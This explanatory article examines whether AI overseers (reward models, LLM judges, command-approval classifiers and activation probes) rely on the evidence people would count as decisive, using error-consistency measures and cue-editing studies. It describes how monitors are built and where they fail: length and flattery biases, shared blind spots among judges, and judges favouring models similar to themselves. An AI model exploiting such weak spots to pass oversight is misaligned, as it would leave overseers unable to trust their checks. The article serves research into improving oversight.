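# Do automated overseers rely on the evidence people would count as decisive?

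## What does it mean for two judges to rely on the same evidence?

An automated overseer is an AI system that scores, compares or flags the work of another AI system. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use overseers to train new models, rank existing ones and stop harmful requests or actions, at volumes no human staff could review. People usually check an overseer by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts, but matching verdicts can rest on different evidence. For example, a person and an overseer may both prefer the first of two answers, the person because the second contains a wrong figure and the overseer because the first is longer.

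### The kinds of overseer

A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Most are meant to imitate human preferences, according to *RewardBench 2* (2025), so that developers can use the scores to train a language model. The training data are typically pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, and training pushes the score of the better answer above the score of the worse. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, write the gap between the two scores as a margin:

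*m* = *R*(prompt, better answer) − *R*(prompt, worse answer)

A positive margin counts as a correct verdict, the same scoring rule that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes for a standard benchmark. Suppose a chatbot in training drafts several replies to a request for a dinner recipe. The reward model scores each draft, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more frequent. Whatever raises the score will become more common in the chatbot's later replies, whether or not people valued it.

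An LLM judge is a language model that takes a question, one or more answers and instructions for assessing them, and writes a verdict, often with reasons. In an ordinary example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a judge has to decide which of two sets of advertising slogans better fits a customer's brief.

Monitors work while another AI system is in use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a monitor that replaces the user's click on "approve". Before a coding assistant runs a command that could do damage, a classifier allows or blocks it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the assistant's commands but none of the assistant's own prose, so that a persuasive justification cannot sway it.

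Some monitors take a model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the internal numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt, and a probe is a small classifier trained on them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe turns the activations into a score and raises a flag if the score is above a set threshold. Because the model computes its activations anyway, a probe needs far less computation than a second language model. Google now uses such probes in the public versions of Gemini.

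### Same verdicts, same mistakes, same evidence

Accuracy compares judges only by their verdicts. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) point out in *Beyond accuracy* that two systems can be equally accurate while using very different strategies. The difference is hardest to detect when both are nearly always right. Since judges that share a strategy should make mistakes on the same items, the paper compares people and image-recognition networks mistake by mistake, using a measure called error consistency.

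Two judges that share a strategy must give the same outputs, including the same errors, but they can also do so with different strategies. For example, Quicksort and Mergesort, two standard procedures for sorting a list, always return the same list but go through different steps.

Two judges can reach the same verdict for very different reasons, as an example from Wang and colleagues shows. A customer asked for advertising slogans for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100, which a human expert took to mean characters. One set of slogans left out the product's name and broke the limit. The other included the name and kept to the limit, but dropped the idea of playing "in advance" that the customer wanted. The expert preferred the second set, and so did two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. o3's reasons matched three of the expert's four points: the limit, the missing name and the missing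 idea. None of o3-mini's reasons matched. It cited the emojis, the clear labels and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length.

The reasons a model lists are weak evidence of what produced its verdict, since it can generate a plausible list afterward. A more direct test would be to delete the emojis and heading from the winning slogans and ask o3-mini to judge them again.

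### Decisive evidence

That kind of test defines the decisive evidence for a verdict as the part of the input whose removal or change would change the verdict, with everything else held fixed. Suppose a judge rejects an answer that gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 90 °C. If the judge accepts the answer once the figure is corrected, the figure was decisive for that judge. If the judge still rejects the corrected answer but accepts a shorter version, the length was decisive. The definition uses only inputs and outputs, so it applies equally to a person, a reward model and a probe.

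If evidence is decisive only when changing it changes the verdict, an answer with two fatal errors poses a problem. The answer may still fail after either error is corrected, so neither counts as decisive alone, and the experimenter has to change both together. Edits can also alter more than they should, so a careful experiment includes a control edit of the same size somewhere irrelevant.

A cue, meaning any feature of the input that could sway a verdict, may change a score without deciding the verdict. Liu and colleagues measure these two effects separately. They rewrite the better answer to make its formatting, wordiness or tone neutral while keeping its content the same, then recompute its margin over the other answer. The change in the margin measures sensitivity. They also record whether the margin has fallen below zero, which means the preference has flipped. Suppose neutral formatting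 lowers the margin by half a point. A margin of 2.0 falls to 1.5 and the verdict stands, while a margin of 0.3 falls to −0.2 and the verdict reverses. The sensitivity is the same in both cases, but formatting was decisive only in the second. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues treat a longer winning answer as a problem only if the preference disappears after controlling for length.

A judge's reliance on a cue is how much its performance or verdicts change, across many items, when that cue is removed or changed. This can differ from the judge's preference when two cues conflict. The clearest demonstration comes from pictures. An influential experiment tested how people and image-recognition networks named pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a boat's shape with a chair's texture. People mostly went by shape and the networks by texture,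 and many researchers concluded that the networks relied on texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the conclusion does not follow, because a network may follow one of two conflicting cues because that cue is more conspicuous. They suppressed one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. A standard network kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed the texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. People kept 76% on the shuffled pictures. By the team's own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture and shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape, so some of the gap between 80% and 28% is due to the unequal strength of the edits. The comparison between the network and people is safer, since both were tested on the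 same shuffled pictures.

### A judge that counts words

Suppose that in 90 of 100 pairs of answers, the better answer is also the longer one. A judge that checks facts perfectly gets all 100 right, while a judge that always picks the longer answer gets 90, which would look like a good score on most benchmarks.

In a new set of pairs where length and correctness are unrelated, the better answer is the longer one half the time. The fact-checker still gets 100, but the word-counter gets 50, the same as a coin toss.

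Real judges are more likely to mix methods. Suppose a judge checks facts on a randomly chosen share *f* of the pairs and picks the longer answer on the rest. If the longer answer is better in a share *r* of pairs, the judge's expected accuracy is *f* + (1 − *f*) × *r*.

| Judge | Better answer longer in 90 of 100 pairs | In 50 of 100 | In 10 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks facts | 100 | 100 | 100 |
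| Checks facts on 60% of pairs, counts words on the rest | 96 | 80 | 64 |
| Counts words | 90 | 50 | 10 |

The scores of a judge that always checks facts and one that never does differ by only ten points on the familiar pairs, but by fifty on the balanced pairs. When the cue and the right verdict go together in a benchmark, important differences between judges produce small gaps in score that are easy to overlook.

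Comparing two judges' mistakes reveals more about whether they rely on the same evidence than comparing their accuracy, but it doesn't settle the question. A careless fact-checker that errs on ten of the original pairs at random would also score 90, yet on average it would share only one mistake with the word-counter. A judge that counts sentences could share all ten if longer answers always have more sentences. Telling those two counters apart requires editing the answers. If one long sentence is split into several short ones with the same total number of words, the sentence-counter's verdict can change but the word-counter's cannot.

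*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five real reward models on something close to this toy case. For each school arithmetic problem, the researchers generated a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average, against 184 for the wrong one) and a padded correct answer of about 477 words. An older reward model, based on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers had ordinary lengths, but favoured the correct answer at a high rate once it was padded. Several newer models erred the other way and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. A judge relies on length whether it rewards long answers or penalises them.

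### Shortcut learning

Length in the toy case is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right verdict on familiar data but does not make it right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many separately known failures under that name and defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions.

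In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the positions changed, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location rather than shape. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on similar pictures could have shown which rule the network had learned, and nothing in the data showed that shape was the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", even if people tend to have firm expectations about it.

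Animals can also succeed at a task by using evidence that people don't expect. Geirhos and colleagues retell the story of laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by seeing fine differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were in fact smelling the paint. People had wrongly assumed that if the rats performed as well as a human, they must be using a human strategy. Geirhos and colleagues saw researchers making the same assumption about neural networks.

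The best-documented case from that period concerns networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, which several groups announced early in the pandemic. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such systems to examine them. As in the original work, the positive and negative images came from different places. The 408 positives came from scientific publications and websites, and the more than 112,000 negatives came from a single American hospital, so any systematic difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

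The team then looked for the cues responsible. Maps of the most influential regions often highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the picture and the small markers that tell left from right, whose style differed between the sources. The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four changed the output more than the marker swap did. This experiment measured how far the score shifted, not how many diagnoses changed, so in the terms used above it demonstrates sensitivity to the marker. The evidence of reliance is the loss of performance in Spain.

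Even that loss probably understates the problem. Some shortcuts, such as how a patient was positioned, worked in both collections, so a network that used them would still look accurate at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. Little harm seems to have followed. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, reported DeGrave's view that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent".

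### Why the tests come from vision science

Most methods for finding out whether two judges use the same evidence began with pictures, which researchers can control unusually well. They can smooth a photograph's texture with a filter, break up its shape by shuffling its parts, or remove its colour by converting it to grey. They can then measure how much of the targeted cue an edit removed and how much of the other cues it left.

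People and networks can also do the same task on the same pictures, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann treat as a prerequisite for comparing their errors. In the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, twenty participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds before a burst of visual noise replaced it, which left little time to reconsider, and then chose among 16 categories. The networks received the same images, and the researchers sorted their outputs into the same categories. The way participants give their answers may also affect the results. In the earlier experiment with conflicting cues, participants answered by clicking on silhouettes of the objects, which Burgert and colleagues suspect made them more likely to choose by shape. Their own participants chose from a list of names.

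Evidence is much harder to isolate in written answers. Extra words nearly always add meaning, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their neutral rewrites may occasionally alter useful information or leave part of the cue behind. Comparing two long answers takes a person minutes rather than a fifth of a second, and two people may disagree about which flaw was decisive. Arithmetic is one of the easier places to start because a worked solution can grow to nearly three times its length while the final figure stays correct, which is why Fein and colleagues chose it.

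## Do overseers and people fail on the same cases?

Comparing two judges' mistakes requires only their verdicts on the same items and an answer key, so it avoids the difficulty of editing a long answer cleanly. In most tests so far, people and AI systems have failed on partly different cases, and AI systems have shared more mistakes with one another than expected by chance.

### Counting shared errors

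Suppose a person and an overseer each mark the same 400 answers as correct or incorrect. The person gets 80 wrong and the overseer gets 40 wrong, so their accuracies are *a*₁ = 0.8 and *a*₂ = 0.9. If their mistakes are unrelated, the overseer should also misjudge a tenth of the 80 answers the person got wrong, so they should share 8 mistakes.

Two judges agree, in the sense that matters here, when both are right or both are wrong. Unrelated judges would both be right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. The sum is the agreement to expect by chance:

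expected = *a*₁·*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) = 0.74

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond that level as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of 0 means the two judges' errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they err on exactly the same items. A negative κ means they share fewer errors than chance predicts.

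| Shared errors | Items both get right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| 8 | 288 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 24 | 304 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 320 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

In the last row, the person made all 40 of the overseer's mistakes and 40 more that the overseer avoided. The overlap is as large as it can be, but κ is only 0.62 because the person made more mistakes. Observed agreement cannot exceed 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies, so κ can reach 1 only if the judges are equally accurate. A low κ may therefore mean that the judges make different mistakes, or only that one makes many more than the other.

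### People and image classifiers

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and image-recognition networks in 2020, using pictures and human answers from the earlier experiment on shape and texture. Ten people had named 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues, 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes. The study compared them with sixteen standard networks and CORnet-S, a brain-inspired network regarded as the best available model of the part of the brain that recognises objects.

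On the pictures with conflicting cues, κ between two people averaged 0.331. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, and 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, a brain-inspired one. The two networks made much the same mistakes, with a κ of 0.711 between them. The team concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies.

The 0.068 is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. The answer key counted only the shape as correct, so a network that classified by texture was marked wrong. By this key, people were right on about 78% of the pictures and ResNet-50 on 18%. With that gap in accuracy, κ cannot exceed about 0.12. On the line drawings the gap was even wider, and the maximum κ was about 0.05. The low κ values therefore mostly reflect the networks' much lower accuracy. On ordinary photographs, people and networks were both right about 96% of the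 time, and the team still found a large difference in their errors. However, that comparison included just two people and few mistakes.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) followed up with far more data and better networks in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of distorted or altered pictures, collecting 85,120 human answers. The best networks now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images, made the most human-like errors. Its κ with people averaged 0.281, against 0.208 for ResNet-50. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) puts the average between two people at 0.43.

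CLIP was right on 71% of the pictures and people on 72%, so overall accuracy cannot explain CLIP's shortfall, though their accuracy may still have differed on particular distortions. Higher accuracy also did not guarantee more human-like errors. The most accurate network, Noisy Student, was right on 83% of the pictures but had a κ of only 0.169.

On five sets of pictures, including sketches and silhouettes, people did better than the networks, and the more accurate networks made errors more like people's. This was not true of the other twelve sets, where the networks did better than people. The cap on κ would produce a pattern like this by itself, because the cap rises as a network approaches human accuracy and falls once the network exceeds it.

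Networks had much more in common with one another. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks trained on similar pictures learn the same shortcuts. If so, two different designs trained on the same pictures should share more errors than two copies of one design trained on different pictures. The table gives each network's κ with a standard ResNet-50.

| Compared with a standard ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylised pictures | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Conflicting cues |
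|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16: different design, same training pictures | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50: same design, training pictures with altered textures | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The prediction held on all five sets, though only barely for silhouettes. Part of the drop may again come from unequal accuracy, since a network trained on altered textures should do better on stylised pictures. Still, the results suggest that two overseers with different designs may make similar mistakes if they learned from similar data.

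### How firm are these numbers?

A κ from a few hundred items is imprecise, because a handful of items can shift it. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) measured this imprecision with a bootstrap. They drew items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set was the same size, and then recomputed κ. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the κ values form a confidence interval.

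In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, which is roughly the gap between human–human and human–network κ in the 2021 study. By a standard approximation, the interval for the κ of 0.31 in the worked example runs from about 0.19 to 0.43.

When the team added confidence intervals to the 2021 results, the main finding held: people shared more errors with each other than with any network. The ranking of networks was less certain, because each network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten could have ranked second for error consistency.

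Klein and colleagues also interpret κ as a rate of copying. Suppose an overseer copies a person on a share *p* of items, so that it is right when the person is right and wrong when the person is wrong, and judges the rest independently. They agree on all the copied items and at the chance level on the others, so observed agreement is *p* + (1 − *p*) × expected agreement. If both are equally accurate, the formula for κ then gives *p*. A κ of 0.3 therefore means that their errors overlap as much as if one had copied the other on 30% of items.

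When the overseer and the person have different accuracies, κ equals *p*, the share of items on which one copies the other, times a correction factor. In the worked example, the factor is 1.23 if the overseer copies the person, so a κ of 0.31 corresponds to copying on 25% of items. If the person copies the overseer instead, the same κ corresponds to copying on 44% of items.

The factor disappears if the person is right on exactly half the items. Klein and colleagues therefore advise researchers who compare several networks with people to choose items that people get right about half the time. This makes κ easier to interpret but doesn't remove the cap. If people are right on 50% of items and an overseer on 90%, the overseer makes too few mistakes to copy people on more than 20% of items, so κ cannot exceed 0.2. The paper's other rules of thumb are to use at least 1,000 items per judge and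 to aim for an accuracy near 75%, partly because participants lose motivation when a task is too hard. The 75% target conflicts with the advice to choose items that people get right about half the time.

### Evidence that people never received

Some of the gap in vision arises because people saw less fine detail than the networks did. In the 2021 experiments, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and in that time the eye and the early stages of visual processing pass on little of the fine detail that the networks received in full. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the pictures before giving them to a large CLIP-type network, its κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37. The most effective amount of blur was close to the loss of detail in human vision at that viewing time.

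Blurring also lowered the network's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average, which by itself allows a higher κ. But the smaller CLIP network of 2021 was already nearly as accurate as people, yet its κ was only 0.281, so matching the evidence probably accounts for part of the increase.

An accurate overseer cannot be very human-like by this measure. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest κ any system could achieve with the people in these experiments is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. As accuracy approaches 100%, the highest possible κ falls to zero. They expect the same trade-off beyond their benchmark, because a machine that outperforms people must use features that people do not.

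### Newer models and other tasks

On some visual tasks, the newest models make much the same errors as people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested vision models on Gestalt grouping, the tendency to see separate elements as belonging together. The strongest models' agreement (κ) with a panel of ten people was 0.54 to 0.59, above the average of 0.489 between two panel members. Matching a panel's average may be easier than matching one erratic individual, so the fairer comparison is with the most typical member, whose agreement with the panel was 0.616, close to the best models' scores.

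The result was different for document search. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested people and AI agents on the same questions about collections of documents. People and an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro both answered about 82% correctly, so the cap on κ doesn't matter here, but κ was only 0.24. At those accuracies, the agent failed on about 38% of the questions that people failed, compared with 18% expected by chance. Other agents had a κ with people as low as 0.06, while pairs of models of similar ability typically had a κ between 0.4 and 0.6.

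People and models can also find different categories of question hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found that people were least accurate on mathematics (76%) and most accurate on questions about images (84%). Eighteen models showed the reverse order, with 98% on mathematics and 83% on images. The models often made mistakes in counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. People and models answered different sets of questions, and the authors had written them to make models fail, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

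*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gives a counterexample from everyday reasoning about where things are. People and language models made similar mistakes on individual items, and both could change their answers when a single word or the framing of a problem changed. Different language models also failed on the same items. Models may learn people's habits from text about everyday situations, which would make shared errors likely in this kind of reasoning.

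*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) tried to estimate how much of the evidence behind people's answers an AI also used. The overlap was large in mathematics, where people and AI both follow standard procedures, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The smaller of two AI models overlapped more with people, which fits the idea that a more capable model draws on evidence people miss. These estimates come from statistical patterns in many people's answers, not from experiments that changed the evidence. The authors do not treat them as precise.

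In all of these studies, the models answered questions rather than judging answers. The studies show that humans and AI can make different errors even when they are equally accurate, but not how large the difference is for any particular reward model or monitor.

### When both are wrong in different ways

Error consistency records only whether each judge was right. If one judge calls a picture of a car a truck and the other calls it a dog, the two count as agreeing because both are wrong.

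The choice of measure can change which network looks more human. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) compared a ResNet with a vision transformer, a newer design, on pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The transformer had the higher κ with people. The team then sorted the errors into 240 types, one for each way of mistaking one of 16 categories for another, and measured how far each network's mix of errors was from the human mix. By that measure, the ResNet was closer to people.

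*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapts error consistency to language models. Its version, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities a model gives to all the options instead of just its top answer.

For each multiple-choice question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each picked an option at random according to its probabilities. Averaging over the questions gives the observed agreement. With *k* options per question, and with *a*₁ and *a*₂ now standing for the average probability each model gives to the correct option, the agreement to expect by chance is:

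expected = *a*₁·*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1)

The division is there because two unrelated models that are both wrong would pick the same wrong option only once in *k* − 1 times. With four options and averages of 0.7, expected agreement is 0.52, compared with 0.58 under the original measure. The formula for κ is the same as before.

Using probabilities also avoids treating near-ties as firm disagreements. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ although their probabilities are almost identical. CAPA calculates an agreement of 0.50 for this pair, nearly the same as the 0.51 it gives when one model is 99% sure of the first option and the other is only 51% sure of it. An LLM judge choosing between two answers can be wrong in only one way, so only the use of probabilities makes a difference in that case.

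### Judges that share a model's mistakes

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether LLM judges favour models that make similar mistakes to their own. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions from many fields. The same models and judges also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, so the researchers could measure their true accuracy and how similar their errors were.

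Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because a more accurate model deserves a higher score and also tends to resemble an accurate judge. With the model's accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and remained statistically significant for each.

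In one example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B ranked a weaker model from its own family above a stronger one from Meta. It marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice test and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

A likely reason is that a judge with no answer key compares each answer with the one it would give. If it would make the same mistake, it will mark the wrong answer as right. Leaving the judge out of the ranking would therefore not remove the bias, since other models can share its errors.

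Similar errors also matter when one model is trained on another's verdicts. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, as people might one day train systems more capable than themselves. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The strong models began at 75.1% accuracy on average, and their weak supervisors, which had been trained for the tasks, scored 79.2%. After learning from the supervisors' labels, the strong models reached 82.5%.

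The improvement was larger when the two models' errors differed more, with a correlation of −0.85 between error similarity and improvement. Controlling for the accuracy gap between the models weakened the correlation to −0.35, so much of the original correlation came from how much more accurate the supervisor was initially.

The researchers also trained the strong models on the correct labels to see what the weak supervisor had contributed. On test items that these models got wrong but the weak supervisor got right, the strong models trained by the supervisor were right 42% of the time. The strong models had therefore learned something from the weak supervisors that they did not learn even from correct labels.

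Goel and colleagues then compared 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors, even after the correction for chance. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions. If the trend continues, overseers will become less able to catch other models' mistakes just as people come to depend more on this oversight.

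None of these results shows that similar errors cause biased verdicts or smaller gains. To prove that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do this reliably. The judges were also open models from 2024, much weaker than today's best.

### Do several judges help?

Developers sometimes have several LLM judges vote, which works best if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges with the same accuracies would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

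The paper converts this overlap into a number of effective votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges (2.18). Many of the judges' joint failures came from giving the label "contradiction" too often, which accounted for 51% of the confusions on the 51 items, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of the full set.

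Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined items that two models both got wrong, using three datasets, one of which covered 349 models. The two models often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the authors knew of no public connection between the two.

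*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar overlap between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as two of the Claude models more often than chance could easily explain. The evidence was weaker for the third and newest, Claude Opus 4.7, with only 12 questions that both models got wrong. The models tended to repeat these shared mistakes when asked repeatedly, so high confidence did not rule out an error.

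Forecasting allows a rough comparison with people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Earlier research with other questions typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The difference is large, and removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training did not reduce the models' correlation. A second human forecaster therefore usually adds more new information than a second model does.

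### Shared errors without shared evidence

A high κ doesn't prove that two judges rely on the same evidence, as with the word-counter and the sentence-counter. Some items are also harder than others. A judge that goes by shape and one that goes by texture may both misjudge a badly blurred photograph. Two competent judges will also both seem wrong wherever the answer key is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* lists flawed questions among the possible reasons for its results.

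A low κ can be misleading too, because two people who use the same method will lose concentration on different items, and these slips lower κ even when both people rely on the same evidence. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a reviewer attributed 244 of 248 wrong human answers to mistakes by the person rather than problems with the question. Wolff and colleagues expect the same difficulty in vision if people have longer to look, because lapses of attention would then make up more of the remaining errors. Having each person judge the same items twice would help by showing how often people agree with themselves.

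The measure is least useful for the most accurate overseers. If an overseer makes no errors, observed and expected agreement both equal the person's accuracy, so κ is zero whatever the overseer relies on. If neither makes an error, the formula divides zero by zero. κ can stay near zero even when the overseer makes a few errors. If the overseer in the worked example erred on only 4 of the 400 items, and the person's errors included all 4, κ would be 0.08. An experimenter has to give such an overseer harder items or edit the evidence to find out what it relies on.

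## Which cues sway an overseer more than they sway people?

An experimenter can set two cues against each other to see which one a judge follows, or weaken one cue and measure how much worse the judge does. The two methods can give opposite answers about the same judge, as a long dispute over image-recognition networks shows. Such tests of overseers suggest that reward models prefer long, technical or vague answers more often than people do, and that LLM judges prefer flattering answers more often than people do. People prefer lists about as much as reward models do.

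### Shape against texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known conflict test, which uses pictures of objects with the wrong texture. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were then the standard design for image recognition. The team took 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles. They used a procedure called style transfer to repaint the objects with textures from other categories, so that a cat, for example, had an elephant's skin. All four networks in the main test had recognised the original pictures correctly, so a network that labelled this cat an elephant could still recognise an ordinary cat.

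Participants chose one of 16 categories after seeing each picture for 300 milliseconds. The instructions told them that no answer was right or wrong. The team then counted the answers that matched either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People's shape bias was 95.9%. The networks ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Another ResNet-50, trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, had a shape bias of 81%, so the preference for texture came largely from the training pictures rather than the network's design.

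The shape-bias formula ignores answers that match neither cue, so very different networks can get the same score. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares a network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% with one that names them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, but the first rarely recognises either cue.

The score also depends on which answers the experimenter allows. Networks trained on the standard ImageNet dataset have 1,000 possible labels. With all 1,000 available, the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested named the shape in 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%, on average. When the team restricted the labels, as the original test does, the averages rose to 20% and 30%. Shape's share of the answers that matched either shape or texture therefore rose from about 16% to 40%, although the networks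 and pictures were the same.

People's strong preference for shape may also have a simpler cause, which is that they go by the shape when they can't tell what the texture is meant to be. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name either the shape or the texture in pictures from the original test. Agreement between them was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

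### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object to the conflict test on three grounds. Style transfer mixes the cues, because transferring a chair's texture also transfers the chair's colours and parts of its outline. It also spreads the texture over the background, so a network that adds up local patterns across the whole picture receives more evidence for the texture than for the shape. Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have favoured shape.

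The team ran its own test, which weakens one cue at a time, on eleven networks besides the basic ResNet-50. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept after each edit. Shuffling a three-by-three grid of pieces disrupts an object's overall shape, and shuffling a six-by-six grid also breaks up its parts.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
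|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3, a small CNN | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| CLIP, trained on captioned images | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Better training more than doubled ResNet-50's score on images without local shape, and CLIP nearly matched people on every edit. Some of the remaining gap between networks and people comes from the scoring. The team counted a network's answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 50%, whereas people could choose the most likely category or click "not clear". When the team accepted each network's top answer instead, ConvNeXtV2 scored 75% without local shape, almost the same as people. The basic ResNet-50 rose only to 36%, so it differs from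 people under either scoring rule.

The basic ResNet-50 also lost more than people did from all four edits. Part of its difficulty may therefore come from unfamiliar pictures in general rather than from missing local shape, although removing local shape caused by far its largest loss.

Training data also affected which cues networks relied on. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on medical and aerial images. The medical networks stood out most for how much worse they performed without colour, which often helps with diagnosis. Networks for aerial images, whose categories include fields and residential areas, depended more on texture than networks for everyday photographs did.

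Because the edits differ in strength, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put them on a common scale before comparing a network's reliance on shape and on texture. They described each picture with a fixed set of measurements and calculated how well these separated the 16 categories. If *J* is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, the damage done by an edit is:

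damage = 1 − *J*(edited pictures) / *J*(original pictures)

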